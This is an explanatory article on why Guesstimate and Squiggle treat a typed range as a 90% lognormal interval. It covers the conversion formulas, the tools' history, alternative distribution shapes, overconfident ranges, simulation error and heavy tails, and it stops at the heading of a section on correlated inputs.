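# Lognormal distributions as the default for uncertain quantities in Guesstimate and Squiggle

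## How do Guesstimate and Squiggle turn a range into a distribution?

Guesstimate and Squiggle are free tools for calculating with uncertain numbers. Guesstimate is a spreadsheet that runs in a web browser, and Squiggle is a small programming language for writing estimates. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) maintains both. They have a following among forecasters and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, often with explicit arithmetic. Users can type a range such as "1 to 100" where an ordinary spreadsheet needs a single number. Either tool can then turn the range into a lognormal distribution, which spreads probability over positive values and has a long upper tail.

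Someone who has seen similar jobs might estimate that cleaning up a polluted site nobody has surveyed will cost between $1 million and $100 million. To calculate with that range, a program also needs a measure of how sure the person is of the two ends, and of how likely the values between and beyond them are.

By convention, both tools treat the range as a 90% interval. This means the modeller thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lower end and a 5% chance that it is above the upper end. Both tools call this a "confidence interval", which here describes the modeller's belief, although in statistics the term usually describes a procedure applied to data. Guesstimate's *Confidence Intervals, Histograms, & Distributions* defines it as being confident "to a certain degree" that the value will fall within the range.

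A range alone doesn't determine a distribution, because many curves have 5% of their probability below 1 and 5% above 100. Guesstimate and Squiggle therefore assume a lognormal distribution by default, which means that the quantity's natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so $10 million is the midpoint of the range in the clean-up example, and a cost between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $10 million and $100 million (45% each).

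### The conversion

Call the ends of the range a and b, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm. In any normal distribution the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations below and above the mean. Therefore

ln a = μ − 1.645σ
ln b = μ + 1.645σ

Adding the two equations gives μ, and subtracting them gives σ:

μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2
σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29

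The median, which the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below, is e^μ, or √(ab). The mean, or probability-weighted average, is √(ab) · exp(σ²/2). It is always higher than the median because a value ten times the median raises the average far more than a value one tenth of the median lowers it.

For "1 to 100", ln 100 is 4.61, so σ is 4.61/3.29 = 1.40. The median is 10 and the mean is 10 · exp(0.98), or 26.6. The expected cost of the clean-up is therefore $26.6 million, although there is only about a 24% chance that it costs more. Since σ depends only on the ratio b/a, a range of 10 to 1,000 gives a distribution with the same shape and every value ten times larger.

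### Multiplying two ranges

Suppose now that a region has somewhere from 1 to 100 such sites and the modeller wants the total cost. Multiplying the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together gives a range of $1 million to $10 billion, which is too wide for a 90% interval. If the two inputs are independent, both land above their upper ends only once in 400 times.

Guesstimate uses Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the algebra with repeated random draws. According to Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program draws many values of X and many values of Y, then multiplies them in pairs to build up the distribution of X × Y. To draw from a lognormal, a program can pick a random number z from the standard bell curve and compute exp(μ + σz). In one trial, z might be 0.5 for the cost per site, which gives $20.1 million, and −1.2 for the number of sites, which gives 1.86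 (the model allows fractional sites). The total for that trial is $37.5 million. After thousands of trials, the program sorts the totals and computes the median, the mean and the percentiles.

In this case, a formula gives an exact answer to check against. Multiplying two quantities adds their logarithms, and the sum of two independent normal variables is normal. Their μs add, and so do their σ² values. The new σ is 1.40 × √2 = 1.98, so the product has a median of 100, a mean of about 710, and a 90% interval of about 3.9 to 2,600. The shortcut's range of 1 to 10,000 is a 98% interval. *Simple Squiggle* (2022), a stripped-down parser for checking Squiggle models, uses only such formulas and accepts only multiplication and division of numbers and lognormals.

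The formula fails when a model includes addition, because the sum of two lognormals is not lognormal. Simulation still works, and this generality is Guesstimate's stated reason for using it. However, simulation adds some random error to the results, mostly in the tails, and the results depend on the assumption that the inputs do not vary together.

### Why not calculate with single numbers?

A modeller who wants only the expected value of a product can multiply the inputs' means in an ordinary spreadsheet, provided the inputs are independent. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks this in Squiggle with the fuel cost of a road trip, and both methods give $49.18. The post states the rule for normal and lognormal inputs, but it holds for other distributions too. Vasco Grilo points out in a comment that many people take the geometric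 midpoint √(ab) as their best guess, which is the lognormal's median rather than its mean. Multiplying two inputs of "1 to 100" this way gives 100, while the expected product is 710.

Division is different. The mean of 1/Y is not 1 divided by the mean of Y, because the small values of Y that barely affect its own mean produce very large values of 1/Y. For a lognormal the true answer is exp(σ²) times the naive one. The forum post found by experiment that dividing by the mean gives a result 0.3% too low when the divisor's upper bound is 1.2 times its lower bound, 4.3% too low at 2 times and 39% too low at 10 times. The formula reproduces all three figures and extends them to wider ranges:

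| Upper end ÷ lower end | σ | Mean ÷ median | Shortfall from dividing by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 1.002 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.02 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 39% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 2.66 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 9.07 | 98.8% |

The standard example for Squiggle, which Rethink Priorities' *Squigglepy* repeats in Python, shows the effect in a complete model. It estimates the number of piano tuners in New York from three ranges: a population of 8.1 to 8.4 million, a share of people with pianos of 0.2% to 1%, and 2,000 to 50,000 pianos per tuner. The formulas above give a median of 3.7 tuners, a mean of 6.7 and a 90% interval of roughly 0.6 to 22. Dividing the mean number of pianos by the mean number per tuner gives 2.6, well under half the correct mean. About 80% of the output's σ² comes from the pianos-per-tuner range and nearly all the rest from the share of people with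 pianos, so a better population figure would barely reduce the uncertainty.

With still wider ranges, the two methods can give very different answers. The forum post divides the number of stars in the galaxy by the number of stars per inhabitable planet, using ranges that span two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The single-number method gives 100 million inhabitable planets, while the simulation gives a mean of 3.5 billion and a median of 220 million. The gap between mean and median, which no single figure could convey, matters to anyone asking what is likely rather than what to expect on average.

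For those who want to stay in a spreadsheet, Grilo suggests replacing each division by Y with multiplication by the mean of 1/Y, which a tool such as Guesstimate can calculate once. If Y is lognormal, this mean is exp(σ²/2)/√(ab), so no simulation is needed. For the same reason, Grilo prefers charity evaluators to report benefit per dollar rather than dollars per benefit. Multiplying a budget by the expected benefit per dollar gives the expected benefit, but dividing it by the expected cost per benefit does not.

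The case against ranges is mainly about trust. The same post notes that a reader can look up a carmaker's figure of 47 miles per gallon, while an interval of 40 to 47 rests on the modeller's judgement. It also warns that readers may put too much faith in a final interval that came from two rough guesses, and calls its own range for inhabitable planets untrustworthy. Grilo replied that a bare estimate of 0.1% encourages more overconfidence than the same estimate with an interval of 0.03% to 0.3%. That seems right to us for the output, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to check the inputs. The post eventually advises using single numbers when the ratio between the bounds is below 2, or when the calculation doesn't divide by an unknown and only the average matters.

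### How the lognormal came to Guesstimate

Ozzie Gooen announced Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for Monte Carlo simulation, at the end of December 2015. In his launch post, *Guesstimate* (2015), he complained that the available tools were mostly expensive Excel plug-ins and statistical packages that took a long time to learn. Any cell in Guesstimate could hold a range, which users entered in square brackets as a 5th and a 95th percentile. The program drew about 5,000 samples per calculation, even for sums that a formula could have handled.

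Guesstimate launched without the lognormal. On 1 January 2016 a user commented under the launch post that the simulation seemed to produce only uniform or normal distributions. The user thought that people can reason tolerably well about well-behaved distributions by intuition, and that the app would be more useful if it also handled skewed ones, which combine in ways people do not expect. Gooen agreed and put more distributions at the top of the list of features to add once the program was stable.

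Guesstimate version 0.4.0, released in March, added the lognormal to the shapes that a user could easily select for a range, according to Guesstimate's *Releases*. Guesstimate's *4/5/2016 Updates* (2016) presented it as a way to model "non-negative numbers with long tails".

The notation changed soon afterwards, partly because of the new shape. Guesstimate had been displaying ranges with a ± sign, which misled people when the distribution was skewed because it averaged the unequal distances to the two ends. Guesstimate's *4/26/2016 Updates* (2016) replaced the sign with a "low to high" display and said that the interval would always contain the mean. However, a lognormal's mean lies above the whole interval once the upper end is more than about 50,000 times the lower. In May, Guesstimate's *5/17/2016 Updates* (2016) made "5 to 10" the recommended way to type a range.

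Guesstimate's *Input Types* now lists three readings of a typed range. Under the normal reading, "1 to 100" is a 90% interval symmetric about a mean of 50.5, with a 4.7% chance of a value below zero. Under the uniform reading, 1 and 100 are hard limits and every value between them is equally likely, which also gives a mean of 50.5. The lognormal reading has the mean of 26.6 worked out above and requires both ends to be positive. Anyone checking a Guesstimate model therefore needs to see each cell's distribution type as well as its range. Proportions have a separate notation, "1 of 5", which produces a distribution between 0 and 1.

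### Squiggle and its Python version

QURI released Squiggle for public testing in 2022, describing it as a programming-language version of Guesstimate. Plain text suited larger models and let people review and compare versions as programmers do with code. Squiggle kept Guesstimate's word "to" and used it to create a lognormal distribution. Its early documentation said this shorthand was convenient because lognormal distributions are common in practice.

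In 2022, Squiggle's "to" also accepted ranges that no lognormal can represent. The announcement that year modelled New York's yearly population growth as "-0.01 to 0.05", but negative numbers have no logarithm. As one critic read the documentation at the time, "to" meant a lognormal when both ends had the same sign and a normal distribution when the signs differed. The critic objected that if a model calculates the ends of a range, the modeller may not know which shape will result. Squiggle's reference page for distributions, *Dist*, now defines "to" as shorthand for a lognormal with the given 5th and 95th percentiles. It rejects zero and negative values, so a modeller who wants the 2022 growth range has to specify a normal distribution explicitly.

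The critic's larger complaint was that "to" served one special case. It kept the code short for a lognormal with known 5th and 95th percentiles, but someone who had estimated the 10th and 90th percentiles had to rewrite the line and do the conversion by hand. Squiggle's developers agreed, and Squiggle now also builds normal and lognormal distributions from the 10th and 90th or the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the formula for σ, the divisor 3.29 becomes 2.56 for the first pair and 1.35 for the second.

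The choice of percentiles matters a great deal for wide ranges. The median of "1 to 100" is always 10, but the mean is 26.6 if the ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles, about 50 if they are the 10th and 90th, and about 3,400 if they are the 25th and 75th. A modeller who is only 80% sure of this range but enters it in a tool that expects 90% gets about half the mean they intended, without any warning.

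Squiggle, like Guesstimate, now works mainly by simulation. By default, it stores a new distribution as a set of random samples, but users can request the exact formula with the prefix "Sym".

Squigglepy brings the same notation to Python, where the range is written sq.to(1, 100). Peter Wildeford is its main author, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities supports it independently of QURI. Rethink Priorities still gives sq.to(-0.01, 0.05) as an example, so squigglepy keeps the older, more permissive usage, in which a range can start below zero. Users can also change the 90% interval to another width, such as 80%, and correlate inputs with a built-in function. Models may need changes when moved between Squiggle and squigglepy, because normal(1, 3) in Squiggle has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while sq.norm(1, 3) in squigglepy is a 90% interval from 1 to 3.

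## Why use a lognormal rather than another shape?

The lognormal is one of many curves that fit a given range. *How to determine distribution parameters from quantiles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides a spreadsheet that fits six shapes to any pair of percentiles. The table below shows such fits for "1 to 100", read as a 90% interval. It leaves out the logistic and adds the gamma, which, like the lognormal, takes only positive values.

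| Shape | Median | Mean | Chance of a value below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.5 | 50.5 | 4.7% |
| Uniform | 50.5 | 50.5 | 4.1% |
| Gamma | 20 | 31 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 10 | 26.6 | 0 |
| Log-uniform (uniform on a log scale) | 10 | 25.1 | 0 |
| Pareto (a power law) | 2.7 | infinite | 0 |

Every row has the same 5th and 95th percentiles, so a modeller needs some further reason to prefer one of them.

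The principle of maximum entropy does not justify inferring a lognormal from a range alone. It tells a modeller to pick the distribution that adds the least information to what they already know. That distribution is the lognormal if they know the mean and variance of the quantity's logarithm, but someone who types "1 to 100" has supplied two percentiles instead. On a log scale, the principle would then spread the middle 90% evenly between 1 and 100. It doesn't determine a shape for the other 10% unless the modeller also sets outer limits, because that probability can always be spread more thinly. The argument is circular if it relies on the μ and σ that the tools calculate from the range, because they get those values by assuming a lognormal.

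### Positive quantities and ratios

Costs and populations can't be negative, but the normal in the table would produce about 230 negative values in a simulation with 5,000 samples. Dividing by a normally distributed quantity is worse, because the result has no defined mean. The chance of a negative value rises with the width of the range, from less than one in a million when the upper end is twice the lower, to 2.2% when it is ten times the lower, and close to 5% for very wide ranges.

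This argument does not rule out the gamma and several other shapes. *Parametric continuous distributions*, part of the manual for the commercial modelling program Analytica, suggests either the lognormal or the gamma for a quantity with a sharp lower bound of zero, no sharp upper bound, a single peak and a positive skew (a longer tail on the high side). However, a gamma fitted to a 90% interval whose upper end is more than 58 times its lower end is highest at zero and declines from there.

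A better reason for choosing the lognormal is that people often think about poorly known quantities in ratios. An estimate such as "about 10, give or take a factor of ten" is symmetric on a log scale. The lognormal suits such estimates because it is "ratio-symmetric around its median", as Analytica's *Log-normal distribution* puts it.

A modeller who has a best estimate as well as a range can check whether a lognormal is suitable. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, guidance for health simulations, says a lognormal may be appropriate if the published best estimate is close to the lognormal's median, √(ab), where a and b are the ends of the range. For "1 to 100" the median is 10, so a best estimate of 12 would pass but 50 would not. Guesstimate and Squiggle don't make this check when someone types in a range, so users have to do it themselves.

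The forum post on estimating with scarce information, discussed above, compares the normal and the lognormal. When the upper bound is twice the lower, their means differ by only 3.6%. For "0.5 to 50" planets per star, the normal has a mean of 25.25 and the lognormal a mean of 13.32. The author thought the lower figure was more sensible but called this a gut feeling, and looked for support in familiar data. River lengths, city populations and property prices have a large ratio between high and low values, and they are positively skewed. The heights of men, the durations of pop singles and the price of petrol across Florida on one day have a small ratio and are roughly symmetric. The author concluded that a large ratio usually implies positive skew, but admitted that the argument was not rigorous.

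The post also gives a counterexample, the temperature in someone's home town. If the 5th percentile is 0.1°C and the 95th is 30°C, their ratio is 300, yet the distribution is probably symmetric. A lognormal with those percentiles has a median of 1.7°C, but a sensible median would be about 15°C. In kelvin the ratio is only 1.11 and the problem disappears. Ratios of Celsius temperatures have no physical meaning because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

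A short proof gives something close to the author's rule for quantities that can't go below zero. Suppose the distribution has a single peak at m. The curve rises from zero to m, so the chance of a value below any point x in that range is at most x/m. By definition, 5% of the probability lies below the 5th percentile, so the peak is at most 20 times that percentile. For "1 to 100", the peak is therefore at 20 or lower, far from the upper end. This supports a skewed shape, but the gamma and the Pareto are skewed too.

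### Products and reciprocals

The product of two independent lognormals is lognormal, as the clean-up example showed, and so are their quotients and powers. This means a modeller can use either a ratio or its inverse and get the same answer.

In the piano-tuner model, a range of 2,000 to 50,000 pianos per tuner expresses the same belief as a range of 0.00002 to 0.0005 tuners per piano. A lognormal fitted to either range has a median equivalent to 10,000 pianos per tuner. A normal fitted to the first range has a median of 26,000 pianos per tuner, but one fitted to the second has a median of 0.00026 tuners per piano, or one tuner for every 3,800 pianos. In a city with 37,000 pianos, the first median implies 1.4 tuners and the second implies 9.6.

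Like the lognormal, the log-uniform keeps its form when you take reciprocals, but the product of two independent log-uniform variables is not log-uniform. Among families made by shifting and stretching a single curve on the log scale, only the lognormal both has finite variance on that scale and keeps its form when independent variables are multiplied.

Multiplying independent lognormals gives another lognormal, but adding them does not. If one modeller enters lognormals for a project's wages and materials, and another enters one for the total, the two models cannot agree exactly, even if all three ranges are reasonable. The lognormal is therefore a more natural default for quantities that are multiplied together than for those that are added, as in a budget.

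### The central limit theorem

The usual theoretical argument is that the product of many independent positive quantities is approximately lognormal. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the quantities' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent terms approaches a normal distribution. Guesstimate's *Distributions* gives such products as the lognormal's use case.

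The textbook *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) states the multiplicative version of the central limit theorem for n independent factors with the same distribution, whose logarithms have mean μ and variance σ². Dividing their product by e^(nμ) and raising the result to the power 1/√n gives a quantity whose distribution tends to a lognormal with parameters 0 and σ as n grows. The textbook also connects the theorem to Gibrat's law, which describes growth as a series of independent proportional changes.

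*Common Probability Distributions*, a chapter from a forecasting course, explains why growth is often proportional to size. A 20-person company that does poorly might lay off one employee, but a 10,000-person company would have to lay off hundreds for the same relative effect. Forecasts of a company's future headcount, or of US GDP in 2030, are therefore likely to be lognormal, according to the chapter.

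Effective altruists were using the theorem before Guesstimate existed. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, published *Making practical estimates in cases of large uncertainty* on 10 January 2013. The organization began with an estimate of 125 piano tuners in Chicago, with bounds of 30 and 500, and complained that nobody knew what such "bounds" meant. One author might mean the 10th percentile by a lower bound, another the 5th and a third the 1st. The example passes the √(ab) test, since √(30 × 500) is 122, close to the estimate of 125. But the lognormal's mean is 224 tuners if the bounds are the 10th and 90th percentiles, 177 if they are the 5th and 95th, and 147 if they are the 1st and 99th.

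Giving What We Can proposed a lognormal as the standard model for any answer reached by multiplying several estimates, citing the central limit theorem. A spreadsheet would calculate the parameters from a best guess and a confidence interval for each factor. Giving What We Can also warned that when people compare many very uncertain options, those that look best are likely to be overestimated.

Giving What We Can applied the theorem to the final product, whereas Guesstimate and Squiggle apply the lognormal to each input. The theorem justifies this only if the input is itself the product of many unknown factors. That is plausible for GDP in 2030, which will result from years of proportional shocks. The number of stars in the galaxy is already fixed, so the distribution describes only the modeller's uncertainty about it. Someone who estimated that number by multiplying several rough guesses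 could argue that the errors in those guesses multiply too, but someone who typed a range from general impressions could not.

Even when a quantity is a product, the argument for a lognormal shape requires many factors, none of which contributes most of the uncertainty. In the piano-tuner model, most of the uncertainty comes from the pianos-per-tuner range, so the output would largely take the shape of whatever distribution was chosen for that range.

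The approximation is also much better in the middle than in the tails. For example, if five independent factors are each log-uniform between 1 and 10, their product has a 6.2% chance of exceeding 3,162, and a lognormal with the same log-scale mean and variance gives 6.1%. The product has a 0.026% chance of exceeding 31,623, but the lognormal gives 0.097%, almost four times as much. The lognormal also allows values above 100,000, which the product can't reach.

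Frisch and Sornette's *Extreme deviations and applications* (1997) explains why the far tail behaves differently. Under certain conditions on the factors' distribution, a product of n factors reaches an extreme value X mainly when all the factors are about equally large, each near X^(1/n). The product's density at X is then roughly [p(X^(1/n))]^n, where p is the density of one factor, so the tail still depends on the shape of the factors' distribution. Giving What We Can notes in a footnote that convergence "can take a long time in the tail".

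### When another shape fits better

A proportion can't exceed 1, but a lognormal with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 0.95 puts about 4% of its probability above 1. A beta distribution stays between 0 and 1. Analytica's rule for setting one from data starts by treating every proportion as equally likely. After r successes in n trials, the distribution is Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r). One success in five trials gives a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.16, while 200 in 1,000 gives a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.013. Guesstimate's "1 of 5" notation also produces a beta that narrows as the total grows.

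The lognormal works well enough for a tiny proportion, such as the 0.2% to 1% of people who have pianos. For a quantity close to its maximum, a modeller can apply the lognormal to how far the quantity falls below that maximum. For example, the forum post suggests modelling 32 minus the number of teeth in a dental patient's mouth.

A normal distribution is the natural choice for a sum or average of many independent quantities, and for anything that can be negative, such as profit. It is also easier to explain than a lognormal, and the forum post recommends it for narrow ranges, where the two hardly differ.

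A log-uniform distribution can suit a modeller who knows only that a quantity lies between two hard limits and has no idea of its order of magnitude. It gives every factor of ten between the limits the same probability. With hard limits of 1 and 100, its mean is 21.5, compared with 26.6 for the lognormal. Analytica's manual warns that a uniform distribution is rarely appropriate, because people usually know that the middle or one end of a range is more likely than the rest. This seems to be true on a log scale too.

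A modeller who can give three or more percentiles can use the metalog, a flexible distribution that Tom Keelin introduced in 2016. Analytica's *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution* defines it by a formula for the value at each percentile p:

Q(p) = s(p) + m(p) · ln(p / (1 − p))

Here s and m are polynomials whose coefficients the software chooses to match the percentiles supplied. With a lower bound of zero, the formula gives the logarithm of the value instead. Two terms can match a centre and a spread, a third adjusts the skewness, and a fourth adjusts the weight of the tails.

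Suppose someone estimates a 5th percentile of 1, a median of 30, and a 95th percentile of 100. A three-term metalog bounded at zero and fitted to all three puts the middle half of the probability between about 10 and 56. A lognormal fitted only to the 5th and 95th percentiles puts it between about 4 and 26. However, if the percentiles are inconsistent or change too abruptly, there may be no valid three-term metalog that fits them.

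### Choosing a shape for each input

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord chose a shape separately for each input to the Drake equation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The equation multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of stars, which seems to make other civilisations likely, and the lack of any sign of them.

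"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gave six of the factors in the Drake equation log-uniform distributions. The rate of star formation ran from 1 to 100 stars a year, for example, and the share of life-bearing planets that develop intelligence ran from 0.001 to 1. Typing "0.001 to 1" into Squiggle would instead have produced a lognormal with 5% of its probability on shares above 1, which are impossible.

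The seventh factor is the share of habitable planets on which life begins. The paper uses a lognormal for λ, the expected number of times life starts on such a planet. λ has no upper limit, but a share can't exceed 1, so the paper converts λ to a share with the formula 1 − e^(−λ).

Lumina, the company that makes Analytica, rebuilt the model and objected that this input was too wide. The middle half of the distribution for λ runs from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴, so only about 7% of the probability falls on shares between 0.1% and 99.9%. The rest falls on shares very close to 0 or 1.

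Lumina's version gave a 48% chance that there is no other detectable civilisation in the galaxy, close to the paper's 52%. Switching to the paper's alternative, which builds λ from three log-uniform quantities, raised the chance to 84%. When Lumina replaced the share itself with a Beta(1, 10), which has a mean of 9%, the chance fell to 23%. Changing one input out of seven made a large difference, though the beta also removed the extremely low values, so the fall is not due to shape alone. Lumina concluded that the chance of an empty galaxy remains substantial under all these choices. A critic who made the share log-uniform between 0.01 and 1, and also changed several other ranges, got only 6%.

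Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated the distribution of the result by Monte Carlo simulation, so they did not have to assume a shape for it. In Lumina's rebuild, the logarithm of the number of civilisations has a bell-shaped distribution except for a very long tail on the low side. That tail comes mostly from uncertainty about the origin of life.

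## What goes wrong in the tails and when inputs are correlated?

Someone who types "1 to 100" specifies two percentiles, and the lognormal formula determines the values beyond them. The values beyond them barely affect the median, but 40% of the mean comes from values above 100, to which the modeller gave only a 5% chance.

The share of a lognormal's mean that comes from values above its 95th percentile is Φ(σ − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The mean weights each value by its size, and weighting a lognormal this way gives another lognormal with the same σ and a μ that is higher by σ². On the log scale, the old 95th percentile is then 1.645 − σ standard deviations above the new centre, which gives the formula.

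| Range | Mean | Share of mean from the top 5% | Share of mean from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4.0 | 17% | 5% |
| 1 to 100 | 26.6 | 40% | 18% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 287 | 68% | 41% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 5,040 | 88% | 68% |

Few people enter a range as wide as "1 to 10,000", but multiplying narrower inputs can produce a very wide result. If you multiply two independent "1 to 100" inputs, the top 5% of outcomes account for 63% of the product's mean.

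### Ranges that are too narrow

The calculation of σ assumes that the modeller is 90% sure that the quantity lies in the range. Reading "1 to 100" as an 80% interval would nearly double the mean, as noted above, and people seem to be bad at telling such levels apart. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked software developers how long various tasks would take. The developers gave equally wide intervals whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence.

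Most evidence suggests that the ranges people give are too narrow. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author write that studies usually find that 40–60% of 90% intervals contain the true value. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked 285 people for 90% ranges on things like the lifespan of a red fox or the brain weight of a zebra, and also found that the ranges were too narrow (*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*).

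Experts' intervals are better calibrated than non-experts', but they still miss too often. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. Well-calibrated intervals would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' intervals contained an average of 1.82, and the non-experts' contained 0.49.

Small language models make a similar mistake. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked several of them for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time and its 99% intervals 64%, so, like the software developers, it barely adjusted its intervals to the confidence level requested.

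Mandelkern and his co-author doubt that this is irrational. People who give a range are also trying to be informative, and "between 1 million and 1 billion" is a correct but useless estimate of the UK's population. *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated* adds that the experiments rarely give participants a reason to be calibrated. Rewarding people for getting exactly nine out of ten intervals right wouldn't work, because they could give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certainly wrong. This may excuse the participants, but a modeller's software still treats an informative range as a 90% interval.

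If the ranges are centred correctly and the errors are normal on a log scale, a range that contains the truth half the time should have its log width divided by 1.35 instead of 3.29 to get σ. This makes σ 2.44 times larger.

| How often "90%" ranges contain the truth | Correct σ ÷ calculated σ | Correct mean for "1 to 10" | Correct mean for "1 to 100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4.0 | 26.6 |
| 60% | 1.95 | 8.1 | 420 |
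| 50% | 2.44 | 13.6 | 3,400 |
| 40% | 3.14 | 35 | 154,000 |

We doubt the last figure, because the tests mostly used questions outside the participants' own field and a lognormal that wide is unlikely to be right so far into its tail. Still, the mean of a wide range depends heavily on how well the modeller judged their uncertainty, while the median in each column stays the same.

Modellers with a record of past estimates can correct for this. Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction, which starts from a set of questions with known answers. It measures how far each answer fell outside the stated range, then widens all new ranges by enough to have captured the desired share of the old answers. This brought the models' coverage close to the stated levels. Because the models estimated powers of ten, the method in effect multiplied the upper end of each range and divided the lower end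 by the same factor, which would suit a lognormal too.

### Simulation error

According to Guesstimate's documentation, its 5,000 samples per cell are enough for most estimates. For n samples from a lognormal, the standard error of the mean, as a fraction of the mean, is √(exp(σ²) − 1)/√n. With 5,000 samples this is 3.5% for "1 to 100" but 71% for "1 to 10,000". Reducing the second figure to 3.5% would take about 2 million samples. The median has a smaller standard error, about 2.5% for the first range and 5% for the second.

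Most runs also underestimate the mean because they draw too few of the rare, enormous values, while an occasional run greatly overestimates it. A modeller who reruns a model with wide distributions a few times and gets similar answers may therefore still have the wrong mean.

Nuño Sempere found that sampling can underestimate the mean and standard deviation of a wide lognormal when he tested *squiggle.c*, his C library for Squiggle-style estimation. His tests draw between 1 million and 10 million samples and compare their mean and standard deviation with the exact values. For one lognormal with a σ of 4.9, the sampled mean was 87,000 and the true mean 124,000, while the sampled standard deviation was about 550 times too small. With a σ that large, the upper end of the 90% interval is almost 10 million times the lower end. For "10 to 10,000", which Sempere considers a more plausible range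 in practice, the mean passed the test and the standard deviation was 9% too low.

Sempere advises people who care about the far tails to use exact formulas where they can. In *Three Formats of Distributions*, Gooen (2022) calls sampling "very lossy, especially for tails". He suggests that a program could draw extra samples from the tails and give each less weight.

### Is the tail too thin or too fat?

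More samples don't help if the true distribution isn't lognormal in the tail. The main alternative is a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls by the same factor each time the value doubles. In a lognormal, that factor grows with each doubling. If both are fitted to "1 to 100", each gives a 5% chance of exceeding 100. The chance of exceeding 1,000 is 0.05% under the lognormal and 1.1% under the Pareto. The chance of exceeding 10,000 is about 1 in 2.5 million under the lognormal and 1 in 380 under the Pareto.

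One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expected the cost-effectiveness of charitable work to have slightly thicker tails than a lognormal, because various mechanisms in complex systems produce power laws, and a power law could be one of the factors in the product. This is a good argument about the extreme tail, since a power law multiplied by an independent lognormal has a power-law tail. But the commenter also thought that additive effects could thin the tail, and that the lognormal was often decent for practical purposes.

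Another effective altruist compared lognormal and Pareto distributions as priors, or starting beliefs about how much good charitable projects tend to do. The author initially favoured the Pareto because it seemed natural that projects twice as good would be rarer by a constant factor. On a scale where giving cash to poor households scores 1, a rough estimate for work to prevent human extinction was 10⁴⁰, with a standard error of two orders of magnitude. Combining this estimate with a lognormal prior that had a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude reduced the score to 225. Tripling the prior's standard deviation gave 2.5 × 10¹⁴, and one of the Pareto priors gave 6 × 10³⁰.

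The author ended up preferring the narrower lognormal because a Pareto prior implied that $1 for AI safety was worth as much as $94 quadrillion in cash transfers, which the author couldn't accept. This reasoning chooses a tail by its conclusions, and the author admitted that it wasn't great.

A quantity can have an infinite mean even if its logarithm is almost normal. Schmoyer, Beauchamp and colleagues (1996), in *Difficulties with the lognormal model in mean estimation and testing*, point out that this happens when the logarithm follows a t-distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. Under standard assumptions, a modeller who estimates σ from a few data points, instead of treating it as known, gets a t-distribution for the logarithm. Schmoyer and colleagues also simulated data from gamma and truncated normal distributions, and a common test often failed to detect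 that the data weren't lognormal. Mandelbrot (1997), in *A case against the lognormal distribution*, similarly objects that the lognormal's moments (its mean, variance and so on) "depend overly on exact lognormality".

Schmoyer and colleagues concluded that a distribution with a thinner upper tail might be better for estimating a mean. Petroleum geologists have a more physical reason to want one, because a lognormal has no upper limit and a rock formation can hold only so much oil. E. C. Capen began teaching them to use lognormals for oil reserves in 1984, and the practice became an industry standard, according to *The Limitations of Lognormal Distributions*. In 1992 Capen advised geologists to check the high values against common sense and cut the distribution off. They then had to decide how big was "too big", which was also uncertain.

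Where there are enough data, a modeller can estimate the tail instead of assuming it. In 2012, Peter Riley assumed a power law and calculated a 12% chance per decade of a geomagnetic storm as large as the Carrington event of 1859. In *Geomagnetic Storms*, Roodman (2015) tested that assumption with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and rare events.

The method looks only at the largest observations, such as the 300 biggest storms since 1957. For many distributions, the chance that a value already above a high threshold exceeds it by more than y is approximately

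(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which β sets the scale and ξ sets the tail's thickness. The tail follows a power law if ξ is positive and has a hard upper limit if ξ is negative. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), an exponential tail, which is also the limiting case for normal and lognormal distributions. Roodman recounts in Coefficient Giving's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic Big One* that he fitted ξ to the storm data and found that they favoured the exponential. He called Riley's figure "an unrepresentative extrapolation from history".

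The storm record doesn't establish which tail to use for charities or AI, and someone who typed a range from general impressions doesn't have 300 observations to fit. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the forum post about estimating with scarce information, thought the tail's large influence on the mean was a strength of the lognormal if the lognormal described the tail correctly. If it didn't, he suggested limiting the high values. That seems right, but a modeller with only two percentiles can't check whether the tail is accurate.

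### Correlated inputs

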